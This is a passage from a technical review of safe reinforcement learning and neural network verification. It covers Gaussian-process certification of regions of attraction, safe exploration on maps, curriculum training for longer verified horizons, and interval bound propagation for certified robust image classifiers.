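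The method also assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, so if the state and action change by a total distance d, the next state changes by at most L_f·d. The policy and the Lyapunov function V have similar limits, with constants L_π and L_V. Without these limits, a tiny change in the policy could send the machine to a completely different state, and a measurement at one state would give no information about the states around it.

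### The condition at each grid point

As in the method of Richards and colleagues, the algorithm checks V on a grid where every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. It can no longer compute V at the next state exactly, so it uses an upper limit U(x), which is V at the predicted next state plus L_V·β·σ. A level set passes if every grid point in it satisfies

U(x) < V(x) − L·τ, with L = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V.

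The margin L·τ covers the states between grid points. Moving away from a grid point by τ changes V(x) by at most L_V·τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π·τ, so the state and action together move by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then moves by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state changes by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ.

If all the constants are 1 and τ = 0.01, then L = 3 and the margin is 0.03. With V(x) = |x|, the upper limit U can't be below zero, so no state within 0.03 of the goal can pass. A finer grid shrinks this zone but never removes it. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the initial policy is safe on the seed and counting its states and actions there as passing from the start. Taken literally, this assumption covers only the initial policy's actions, so a new policy that acts differently close to the goal would need a separate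 argument.

The margin is also larger than it needs to be. For the system x' = 0.5x + x³ + u, with u = 0 and states up to 0.65, L_f is about 1.77 and L_π is zero, so L is 2.77 and the margin at τ = 0.01 is 0.028. In the previous section, a direct limit on the change in V gave a margin of only 0.0077 for the same grid. The formula gives a larger margin because it adds up separate worst cases, even though V(x) and V at the next state tend to rise together.

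Now suppose that the engineer knows the terms 0.5x + u but not the x³. Even if the GP's best estimate happens to be exactly right, its uncertainty has to fit into whatever is left of the decrease in V after the margin:

| State | Next state | Decrease in V | Left after the margin | Largest σ that passes, with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.049 |
| 0.60 | 0.516 | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
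| 0.65 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

The model has to be more than four times as precise at 0.65 as at 0.50, even though the data come from further in. Growth therefore tends to get harder as the region approaches its true limit.

### The loop

The practical algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Adjust the policy by gradient descent, to reduce both the expected cost of controlling the system and the upper limit U.
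2. Hold the policy fixed and find the largest c for which every grid point with V ≤ c passes the condition.
3. Find the safe state-action pairs. These are the pairs where the state has V ≤ c and the next state also has V ≤ c, even at its upper limit.
4. Choose the safe pair with the widest confidence interval, drive the system there with the current policy as a backup, and take a measurement.
5. Add the measurement to the GP and return to step 1.

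If the region shrinks in step 2, the engineer can go back to the previous policy, whose certificate still holds.

Step 3 is less strict than step 2. The policy must lower V at every state in the region, but an exploratory action may raise it as long as the system stays inside. In the example, suppose the certified region is |x| ≤ 0.5 and the system is at 0.3. The action u = 0.2 takes it to 0.377, which is further from the goal but still in the region, so the policy can bring it back. The action u = 0.4 would take it to 0.577, outside the region, so the algorithm must not try it. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues explore only actions close to what the policy would do, because data about very different actions rarely help the region to grow.

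### What the exploration theorem promises

An algorithm that never left the seed would also certify only true statements, so Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far exploration gets. The theorem assumes that the engineer knows B and the Lipschitz constants, that the noise is limited, that V is given, and that the initial policy is stable on the seed. It also assumes that the system can be driven to any state in the certified region, which they admit is not always possible.

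Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy, no measurement takes the system out of that region of attraction, and after a finite number of measurements the algorithm has found at least as many safe pairs as an idealized algorithm would. The idealized algorithm starts from the same seed and uses the same Lipschitz constants, but it is given V at the next state to within an error ε for every pair it can safely try, and it always picks the best policy. Halving ε at least quadruples the bound on the number of measurements.

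The competitor can fall well short of the true limit. The version of the algorithm that the theorem covers can add a neighbour of a grid point only if V decreases at that grid point by more than L times the distance to the neighbour plus τ. In the example, with u fixed at zero and grid points 0.02 apart, the decrease must exceed 0.083. It is 0.084 at 0.60, just enough to add the grid point at 0.62, but only 0.072 at 0.62, so exploration stops there even with perfect measurements. The true limit is 0.707.

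The theorem applies to an idealised algorithm that finds the policy with the largest certifiable region in every round. This search is intractable in general. The five-step version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

Fixing V in advance also restricts the result, since the certified region is always one of V's level sets. If these have the wrong shape, more data won't help. Richards and colleagues reshaped V by simulating trajectories that started outside the certified region, but on a real machine those trials could end in the crash the method is supposed to prevent. The engineer could test new shapes in the learned model instead, but its predictions are least certain outside the region.

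### Two pendulums and a wrong model

In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) introduced the approach on a simpler problem, keeping both the policy and V fixed and learning only how large the region was. They tested it on a simulated 0.15 kg pendulum whose motor could not return it to upright from more than 30 degrees away. The engineer's model was a linear approximation with no friction and a mass 0.05 kg too low. The seed covered angles up to 5 degrees, at speeds up to 10 degrees per second.

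The region computed from the wrong model alone was larger than the true one, so it included states from which the pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one, though the grid margin made it smaller than it could have been. A wrong model can therefore still lead to a valid region, as long as the error bars are wide enough to cover its mistakes. The error bars don't protect the seed, because the method assumes that the initial policy works there, and the evidence for that usually comes from the same wrong model. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that most models are accurate close to the goal, which is reasonable for a pendulum but would have to be argued again for each new machine.

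The 2017 experiment added policy training. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the engineer's model again had too low a mass and no friction. The initial policy, which was optimal for the wrong model, pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. V was the expected total cost of bringing the pendulum upright from each state, which serves as a Lyapunov function if every state other than the goal has a positive cost. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The new policy controlled the pendulum much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The experiment is good evidence that the loop can work, but it covers only one simulated system with two state variables.

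### A multiplier of two

Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical β too conservative for efficient learning and fixed it at 2 in the pendulum experiment. They note that V then decreases with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly across all states. The theorem about level sets requires V to decrease at all of them.

The difference can be large. A value from a bell-shaped distribution lies below μ + 2σ about 97.7% of the time. If the errors at 100 grid points were independent, the chance that all 100 upper limits hold would be only about 10%. The real probability should be much higher because errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, but the experiment doesn't establish it, and each new round of certification adds another chance of error.

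Even the claim about single states depends on a different assumption from the one in the proofs, which treat g as a fixed unknown function whose norm is at most B. In the 2016 experiment, which also used a multiplier of 2, Berkenkamp and colleagues say they instead model g as a random draw from the GP. Under that assumption, g at a given state lies within two standard deviations of the mean with a definite probability, which isn't the case if g is a fixed function that the kernel describes poorly.

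*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested the multiplier in a study of SafeOpt, a related family of algorithms that tune a controller's settings by trial and use the same kind of interval to avoid unsafe settings. The experiment used 100 random functions with a known norm and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. The measurements came from only a quarter of each function's range, but the check covered all of it. With β = 2, a significant proportion of the intervals failed to contain the function everywhere. The test is demanding, but it is relevant because safe exploration depends on predictions beyond the data.

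Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost" when a fixed number replaces the proper multiplier β. They found that a newer formula for β gives valid intervals only slightly wider than those from the usual shortcuts. The harder problem is that every such formula needs B, and they know of no way to derive B from what engineers typically know about a machine. In their experiments, setting B too low led to significant safety violations. Berkenkamp and colleagues' exploration theorem also needs B.

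There are two proposed solutions. Fiedler and colleagues base safety only on a known Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, and use the GP just to choose what to try next. An engineer can often work out how fast a physical quantity can change, but a wrong constant would still invalidate the guarantee. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but deliberately overestimates it from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe.

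### Making sure there is a way back

From every state in a region of attraction, the system returns to the goal state. When there is no single goal state, the algorithm has to check separately for a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) does this for systems with a finite number of states, such as the cells of a map. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each move leads but not which cells are safe. It adds a cell to the safe set only if measurements show that the cell is safe, a safe path leads to it, and another leads back.

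In a test of SafeMDP on real elevation data from Mars, a simulated rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. The terrain measured 120 by 70 metres and included a hill too steep for the rover and a crater it could not leave. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return got stuck, and one that ignored safety eventually tried a slope the rover couldn't manage. Another version was safe but explored only a small part of the area, because it always measured the most uncertain cell, whether or not the result could enlarge the safe set.

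Turchetta and colleagues also fixed the confidence parameter at 2, aiming for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They explain that every step beyond the known safe set uses up some of the "probability budget" for failure, so a guarantee for the whole run makes the rover very cautious. They also had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and good exploration, because the map's resolution was limited. A rover on unknown terrain would need suitable settings from the start.

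The 2017 method takes its backup policy and continuous states from the control problem. Its rule for choosing measurements comes from this kind of exploration. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that such methods still require a rough model, an initial safe set and a backup controller. Their guarantees hold only with high probability, and GPs become computationally demanding as data accumulate.

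### Cheaper models

The time needed to update a standard GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the GP with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of each state. On a finite map, the algorithm stores running totals for every cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so the update time doesn't grow with the amount of data.

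The error bound has two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other is the Lipschitz constant times λ, because the true value may differ by that much between a cell and the neighbours included in its average, and more data does not reduce it. The method requires a known Lipschitz constant but no bound on the RKHS norm.

Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with SNO-MDP, a GP method from 2020. Neither broke the safety limit on an artificial grid of 20 by 20 cells. On Mars terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds with the new method and 10.73 seconds with the GP method. The GP method entered an unsafe cell once, and the new method never did. The new method needs more measurements, which could matter more than computing time for a real rover. The paper also reports that the new method certified nearly three times as many states, but the count of 1,979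 can't be right because the 40 by 40 grid it describes has only 1,600 cells. The Lipschitz constant was the same as on the artificial grid, so the proof covers the Mars run only if the terrain there changes no faster than that constant allows.

Other recent methods keep the GP and change how they use it. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the GP with less computation and gives error bounds that hold everywhere. A planner then searches for action sequences that pass through the most uncertain states while meeting all the safety constraints. The guarantee holds whether the system is reset after every exploration step or continues from its current state. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires the engineer to start with only a linear model that some controller can stabilise,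 and learns the rest during operation.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the GP and looks for a policy that is safe in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and safety for that sample carries over to the real system. The proof requires a conservative, worst-case number of samples, but the paper reports that far fewer gave safe policies in practice. Using fewer is the same compromise as fixing β at 2, since the proof no longer applies to the version people would actually run.

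### When the same action can have different results

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This assumption doesn't hold for a rover that may slip sideways on sand. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the SafeMDP approach to random movements whose probabilities are known.

When movements are random, one planned path back is not enough, because the robot may leave it. For finite maps, the algorithm starts with the cells estimated to be safe. It keeps those where some action might move the robot back towards the certified set and cannot take it outside the cells under consideration. It then removes any cell where a slip could lead to a dropped cell, and repeats this until no more cells are removed. From the remaining cells, the robot can always try again after a slip, and it will eventually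 get back. The robot may enter new territory only by moves whose possible outcomes all lie among these cells.

They compared this with an earlier method that ignores randomness, which they modified so it could check the next planned state and change its plan. In the finite tests, the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. The continuous tests added random noise to every movement. In the object tests, a simulated arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far.

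| Test | Trials per method | Reached the goal, earlier and new method | Safety violations, earlier and new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite map | 80 | 35% and 100% | 65% and 0% |
| Continuous states | 425 | 41.8% and 70.4% | 49.8% and 6.8% |
| Pushing objects | 55 | 36.4% and 81.8% | 50.9% and 3.6% |

For the continuous tests, Shinde and colleagues dropped the requirement that the robot have a guaranteed way back, because the set of states with a way back is too hard to track without a fine grid. They attribute most of the remaining violations in these tests to poorly chosen GP settings. A variant that lowered β whenever the robot ran out of places to explore reached the goal more often, in 88.5% of trials, but had violations in 9.9%. In the object tests, assuming more randomness eliminated the violations but lowered the success rate to 76.4%. A real robot arm also pushed past weighted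 crisp cans in two arrangements without tipping any too far.

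## Lengthening the verified horizon of a controller

Most of the guarantees in the last two sections hold for all future time and grow by covering a larger region of states. Wu and colleagues instead fix the region where the system may start and increase the number of steps for which they can prove that it stays safe. They assume that a small, known ReLU network describes the dynamics exactly. In their motivating example, a drone needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles on the way to its goal, so a proof for those 50 steps would be useful even if it did not cover later ones.

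### Why longer horizons are harder to prove

To bound the system's state after k steps, the verifier treats the whole run as one network. Each step is the controller followed by the dynamics, and the network chains k of these steps together. A 50-step proof must therefore cover a network 50 times as deep as the one in a one-step proof.

The looseness comes largely from the ReLU units. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, the verifier replaces any unit that could be active or inactive with two straight lines that bound the true output from above and below. If the unit's input lies between −1 and 1, the upper line gives 0.5 at an input of zero, where the true output is zero. If the input range is twice as wide, the error there doubles to 1. Loose limits at one layer widen the input ranges at the next, so the errors build up. After enough steps, the computed set of positions is so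 large that it touches an obstacle, even if no real trajectory does.

Branch and bound helps, but with a fixed number of pieces the bounds still loosen as k grows. Wu and colleagues therefore train the controller so that the bounds stay tight.

### Training one step at a time

They begin with a controller that an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method has already trained, and cut the start region into a grid of cells. They mostly cut along the variables that appear in the safety rules, such as a drone's position and angle. Training then goes through K phases. Phase k works like this:

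1. For each cell, the verifier computes a box that contains every state the system could reach at step k.
2. The cells whose boxes overlap an unsafe region go on a list.
3. The controller trains on the listed cells until the list is empty or the phase runs out of rounds.
4. The cells whose boxes came close to an unsafe region go into a buffer, labelled with the step k.

The training loss is the usual reinforcement learning loss plus λ times a loss on the verifier's limits. Suppose that an obstacle occupies the positions from a to b, and the verifier's limits on the position are l and u. The loss for that cell is

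max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

which is positive only if the two intervals overlap. With an obstacle from 2 to 3 and limits of 1.5 and 2.2, the loss is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If training brings the upper limit down to 1.9, the loss is zero. Gradient descent can achieve this by steering the system away from the obstacle, or by changing the controller so that the verifier's limits fit the true motion more closely. The weight λ rises as this loss shrinks, up to a maximum, so that small overlaps still matter.

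Every later update includes the buffered cells, each checked at the step where it came close to a violation. This discourages changes that help at step 30 but make step 12 unsafe.

### Checking the horizon in segments

Computing the gradient of this loss takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store all k copies of the controller and the dynamics, plus further chains for the cells in the buffer. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the horizon into segments. With a cut at step 10, for example, the verifier computes a box that contains every state reachable at step 10, then starts from that box to reach step 20. Gradients pass only through the last segment, so the memory they need no longer depends on the full horizon.

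The table shows the time for 20 rounds of training on one cell of the lane-following task, in seconds.

| Horizon | With segments | Without segments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 steps | 9.4 | 38.1 |
| 15 steps | 17.4 | 105.9 |
| 20 steps | 24.8 | 185.5 |

The disadvantage is that a box records the range of each variable but not how the variables are related. If only the drones on the left are flying fast, the box will also contain fast drones on the right.

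Drawing a new box after every step can make the proof fail even when the system is safe. Suppose each step rotates the state (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin, and the system starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. No coordinate ever exceeds 1.42. But if the verifier draws a new box around the possible states after every step, the box's half-width grows from 1 to 1.41, 2, 2.83 and 4. If any coordinate above 3 is unsafe, the verifier can prove safety for only three steps. Linear bounds carried through all the steps at once would be exact here, so the proof would work for any number of steps. The choice of steps at which to draw a new box also matters. If the verifier draws one only at every second step, the boxes don't grow, because a square rotated by 90 degrees fits exactly into the old one.

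*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between such methods as a trade-off between computation and tightness. Newer tools offer compromises. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) draws a new box at every step by default and carries bounds through the whole horizon only for the steps where the check fails. It can also split the set of states partway through the run, which on two test systems gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start region into the same number of pieces. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) passes on a linear formula with an error interval instead of a plain box, which preserves much of the relation between the variables. Over ten steps, its sets were slightly looser than joint bounds,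 but the calculation was about 100 times faster.

### Separate controllers for difficult cells

The K phases alone don't give a proof for the whole start region, because some cells may still fail when a phase runs out of rounds, and a gain elsewhere in the loss can outweigh the buffer's penalty. The guarantee comes from a second procedure:

1. Verify the trained controller from every cell over all K steps, and store it with the cells that pass.
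2. Group the remaining cells by the safety rule they might break, such as the obstacle they might hit.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group, using the same phased training.
4. Verify each copy, store it with the cells that pass, and return to step 2 with the rest.

At run time, the system looks up the cell that contains its starting state and uses the controller stored with that cell. Each stored pair of cell and controller has a proof for the full horizon. If the loop finishes, these pairs cover the whole start region. The loop isn't guaranteed to finish, but existing proofs remain valid because later training doesn't change the stored controllers.

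Several controllers can succeed where one fails because the best route often depends on the starting point. Suppose the best route passes an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. A single continuous controller that follows both routes may have to steer straight at the obstacle from somewhere in between. With two controllers, the route can change abruptly at the boundary between cells.

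### Results against five baselines

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five safe reinforcement learning methods, none of which trains on a verifier's limits. In the table, a horizon counts only if the proof covers the entire start region. The two baseline columns may refer to different methods.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best baseline | Reward | Best baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
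| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The proved horizons are between about four and ten times as long as the best baseline's. In lane following, the longer horizon comes with a much lower reward. At each step the car earns up to 1 point, depending on how close it is to the middle of the lane and the target speed. Over 500 steps, the verified car averages about 0.43 points per step, compared with 0.77 for the best baseline. The three-dimensional drone also earns less reward than four of the five baselines, but each of those four hits something or tilts too far when started from more than a tenth of the starting points.

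For RESPO, one of the lane-following baselines, the verifier could prove 80 steps of safety from 99.8% of the cells, but the horizon for the full region is only 7 steps because the worst cell determines it. The share of cells is the more useful measure for someone who can choose where the car starts; otherwise, the full-region horizon matters more.

Better verification would not have extended any lane-following baseline's verified horizon to 80 steps. In tests, each baseline stayed safe for 80 steps from 99.9% of ten million sampled starting points. Wu and colleagues truncate percentages instead of rounding them, so each baseline must have become unsafe in at least one run.

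The comparison of horizons also gives one side an advantage, since each baseline has a single controller, while Wu and colleagues use two for the car and up to four for the planar drone. Their ablation study shows how much of the start region they could verify with only one:

| Task | Best baseline | Wu and colleagues, one controller | Several controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles, 50 steps | 60.4% | 97.6% | 100% |
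| Planar drone, moving obstacles, 50 steps | 57.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Drone in three dimensions, 15 steps | 41.1% | 74.7% | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the baselines therefore comes from training, and the extra controllers close the remaining gap. But the study doesn't separate the effect of the growing horizon from that of the loss on the verifier's limits, because Wu and colleagues report no run that used the same loss and trained for all K steps from the start. Such a run would plausibly go badly, because the limits for an untrained 50-step chain are very loose, but the experiments don't show that growing the horizon was necessary.

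### How much the proof covers

The neural models of the dynamics are tiny, with two layers of six units for the planar drone and two layers of 16 for the three-dimensional drone. Wu and colleagues argue that ReLU networks can represent many systems exactly or approximately. But if the network only approximates the real system, a guarantee about that system also needs a bound on the model's error, which their proof doesn't include. Small errors at each step could accumulate over 50 steps and cause a collision.

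The horizons are also short in real time. The drones take a step every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds.

The evidence beyond the proved horizon comes from tests. The trained controllers stayed safe for 500 steps from all ten million sampled starting points in every task, which no baseline managed. By a standard statistical rule, ten million successes and no failures imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one starting point in three million fails. This is strong evidence that the controllers will stay safe from a point chosen at random from the start region, but it can't rule out a small group of points from which they fail.

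Wu and colleagues see this as a practical compromise. Finite horizons let them use fast verifiers whose bounds they can train on, and in tests the resulting controllers stay safe for far longer than the proof covers. Forward invariance is harder to prove because a state that is safe now can still lead to an unsafe one. A drone ten centimetres from a wall is safe, but not for long if it is flying at the wall. To prove invariance, an engineer has to find a smaller set that excludes all such states and show that the controller keeps the system inside it.

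The trade-off also arises for recurrent network controllers, which have memory. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains that unrolling such a network step by step scales poorly, while searching for an invariant scales better but may be inconclusive.

A finite horizon suits a task that ends, such as passing a row of obstacles, if the proof covers the whole task. For a car that has to stay in its lane all day, an 80-step guarantee is of little use unless something renews it.

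### Longer horizons and unknown dynamics

Shen and Chou also lengthen the horizon during training, starting from a single step. Their loss penalizes the size of the computed sets instead of the sets' overlap with obstacles. Early in training, these sets can be so large at long horizons that training becomes unstable. As the horizon grows, Shen and Chou shrink the uncertainty about the starting state from a large value to the target value.

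The tool took about 0.2 seconds to compute sets over 100 steps for six linked drones with 72 state variables in total. Along the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the region that 100,000 simulated runs reached. Long horizons were still a problem for a single drone under a neural controller. Making the horizon five times as long raised the typical volume of the computed set from 1.9 to 18.6 times that of the sampled region. Those figures exclude runs in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the share of such runs from 42% to 24%.

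Akinwande and colleagues compared six verifiers on 12 standard control tasks with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Their own tool proved the required property in six of the eight tasks where it holds. None of the six tools could handle a 12-variable drone over 50 steps. Wu and colleagues used a different drone, but the result suggests that an outdated verifier was not the only thing limiting them to 15 steps.

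*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) extends the horizon backwards in time. It learns a safety score for the last stretch of the run, freezes it, and uses it as the end condition for the stretch before it. Since the scores are learned from simulated runs, the method on its own doesn't prove safety.

Two follow-ups from Wu and Vorobeychik's group apply the horizon curriculum to systems about which less is known. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains controllers that take only camera images as input. A second network, the generator, produces images from the system's state and a random vector that stands for lighting and other conditions. From each sampled starting state, the verifier covers every value of that vector, and a statistical bound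 extends the result to the unknown distribution of starting states. The proof assumes that the generator can come close to any image the real camera might produce, an assumption that would be very hard to check.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing error limit by learning the dynamics and measuring the learned model's error. It compares the model's predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories and uses conformal prediction to choose error margins wide enough to contain about 90% of the trajectories. The verifier then checks that every state within the margins is safe. During training, the horizon grows by one step whenever the controller passes an approximate safety check, and also at regular intervals if it doesn't. The guarantee therefore depends on a separate check at the end here too.

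The result is a probability. If a share v of N sampled starting states passes the check, the theorem gives a safety probability of at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where α is the chance that the true trajectory leaves the margins, and δ allows for bad luck in the sample. The experiments use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every sampled state passes, the formula gives only about 83%, which is far too low for a passenger aircraft. Smaller values of α and δ would raise this ceiling, but a smaller α also means wider margins, which make the safety check harder to pass. The theorem also assumes that the 90% holds from each starting state separately, while standard conformal prediction ensures it only on average.

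On a cart-pole, the new method gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five baselines gave them for more than 20. Two baselines matched its long horizons on the drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. A long verified horizon is therefore little evidence of a good controller unless the reward is reported too.

### From finite horizons to unlimited time

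A proof that covers K steps would extend to all time if every trajectory were back in the start region at step K, because the same proof would then apply again. Wu and colleagues don't require this, and it would make little sense for a drone flying somewhere else. Other methods prove that the system never leaves some set once it is inside, or that it can always return to a small set already certified for all time.

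Renewing the guarantee at every step works well when a single number determines safety. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verify a neural network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. At each decision, the current concentration plus the new dose's peak contribution must not exceed the safe limit. If the limit is 20 units and the current level is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Earlier doses have already peaked, so their contributions can only fall. The concentration is still within the limit at the next decision, and by induction it always will be. A standard verifier checks the one-step property, and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms the induction. The proof applies to a simplified model of the body.

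Some harder systems also have safety proofs with no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, presented at the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, describes proofs of infinite-time safety for a neural network that tells aircraft when to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The proofs cover some scenarios, and for the unsafe ones the method lists all the regions where the network fails. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) uses the same kind of neural dynamics as Wu and colleagues and divides the states into boxes. For each box, it checks whether a single allowed action would take every state in the box into a target set in one step. If the boxes that pass lead back into one another, some controller can keep the system among them forever, but the trained controller may not.

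*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that renews a finite guarantee while the system is running. Each time the monitor observes the state, it computes the region the system could reach in the near future and checks a safety certificate there. The check covers enough time for an emergency response, such as stopping a vehicle, and must finish before the next observation. This avoids verifying the many states the system never visits. But if a check fails, the monitor can only raise a warning or trigger the emergency response, so safety then depends on that response working from the system's current state.

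## Widening the certified input range of an image classifier

A classifier makes one decision per image and follows no trajectory, so the scope of its guarantee is a range of inputs. Suppose every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and somebody may change each value by up to ε. The network is certifiably robust on an image if a verifier proves that no such change alters the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Verified error is the remaining share. Each proof covers only a small cube of inputs around one image, so a new photograph needs its own proof.

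Besides MNIST, researchers mostly use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs and 200 classes. For colour images they give ε as a fraction of 255, because image files store pixel values from 0 to 255. An ε of 8/255 means each value can change by up to eight levels.

### Carrying a box through the network

Gowal and colleagues train with interval bound propagation (IBP), the cheapest form of bound propagation. IBP describes the possible values at each layer by a box with a centre m and a radius r, which has one entry per coordinate. A linear layer computes Wx + b. Write x as m + d, where no entry of d is larger in size than the matching entry of r. One output of the layer is then its value at the centre plus a sum of terms w·d. That sum is largest when every d has the same sign as its weight and takes its full size, which gives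 the sum of |w|·r. The output box therefore has

centre Wm + b and radius |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. The hidden layer has two ReLU units, with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The score for class A is the sum of the two units' outputs, and the score for class B is always 0.9. On the unchanged image, the units output 0.9 and 0.3, so A scores 1.2 and is the predicted class. If each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, each unit's input can change by up to 2ε, because it depends on both pixels with weights of size 1.

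| ε | First unit | Second unit | Lowest A score, by IBP | True lowest A score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | certified |
| 0.10 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | robust, but IBP can't prove it |
| 0.20 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | not robust |

IBP loses the certificate at ε = 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. At ε = 0.10, a score of 0.8 would require x₂ to be 0.2 for the first unit and 0.4 for the second, which is impossible for any single image. The two units add up to 2x₁, so x₂ cancels out.

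Training can close this gap by changing the network. If both hidden units receive x₁ as input, the A score for this image is still 2x₁, but the box is now exact and IBP certifies every ε below 0.15. To encourage this, Gowal and colleagues take the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest for every other class, and compute the ordinary classification loss on those worst-case scores. They combine it with the loss on the unchanged image, whose weight falls from 100% to 50% during training. Certified training of Lyapunov controllers applies the same principle to regions of states.

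### Why training starts at zero

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how fast the boxes grow in an untrained network. With a common choice of random starting weights, a layer widens the average interval by a factor of √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. A convolutional layer that reads 3 × 3 patches from 64 channels has n = 576, so the factor is 6. Five such layers would multiply the width by nearly 8,000 and turn an ε of 8/255 into a radius of about 240. The scores differ by far less than that, so the worst-case loss provides very little useful signal for training. This problem doesn't arise at ε = 0, where the boxes have no width.

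IBP training also tends to switch off ReLUs, because a ReLU that stays inactive for every allowed change to the input outputs exactly zero, which makes the bound very tight. If too many are switched off, the network can no longer classify well. Shi and colleagues found that this problem got worse when ε rose faster.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the schedule that most recent work follows. Training begins with a short warm-up on unchanged images, often a single epoch (one pass through the training set). Then ε rises from zero, exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. For the remaining epochs, ε stays at its target while the training steps get smaller. A full run on CIFAR-10 takes 160 epochs for a target of 2/255 and 260 for 8/255. The target is sometimes larger than the ε used in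 the final test, which can raise certified accuracy.

Earlier schedules were much longer. One method from 2020 took 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 900 for the warm-up and ramp. Shi and colleagues cut the total to 160 by choosing starting weights that keep the average width of the bounds constant from layer to layer, normalizing every layer, and penalizing loose bounds during the ramp. They suggest that the long ramps were partly a slow search for better starting weights.

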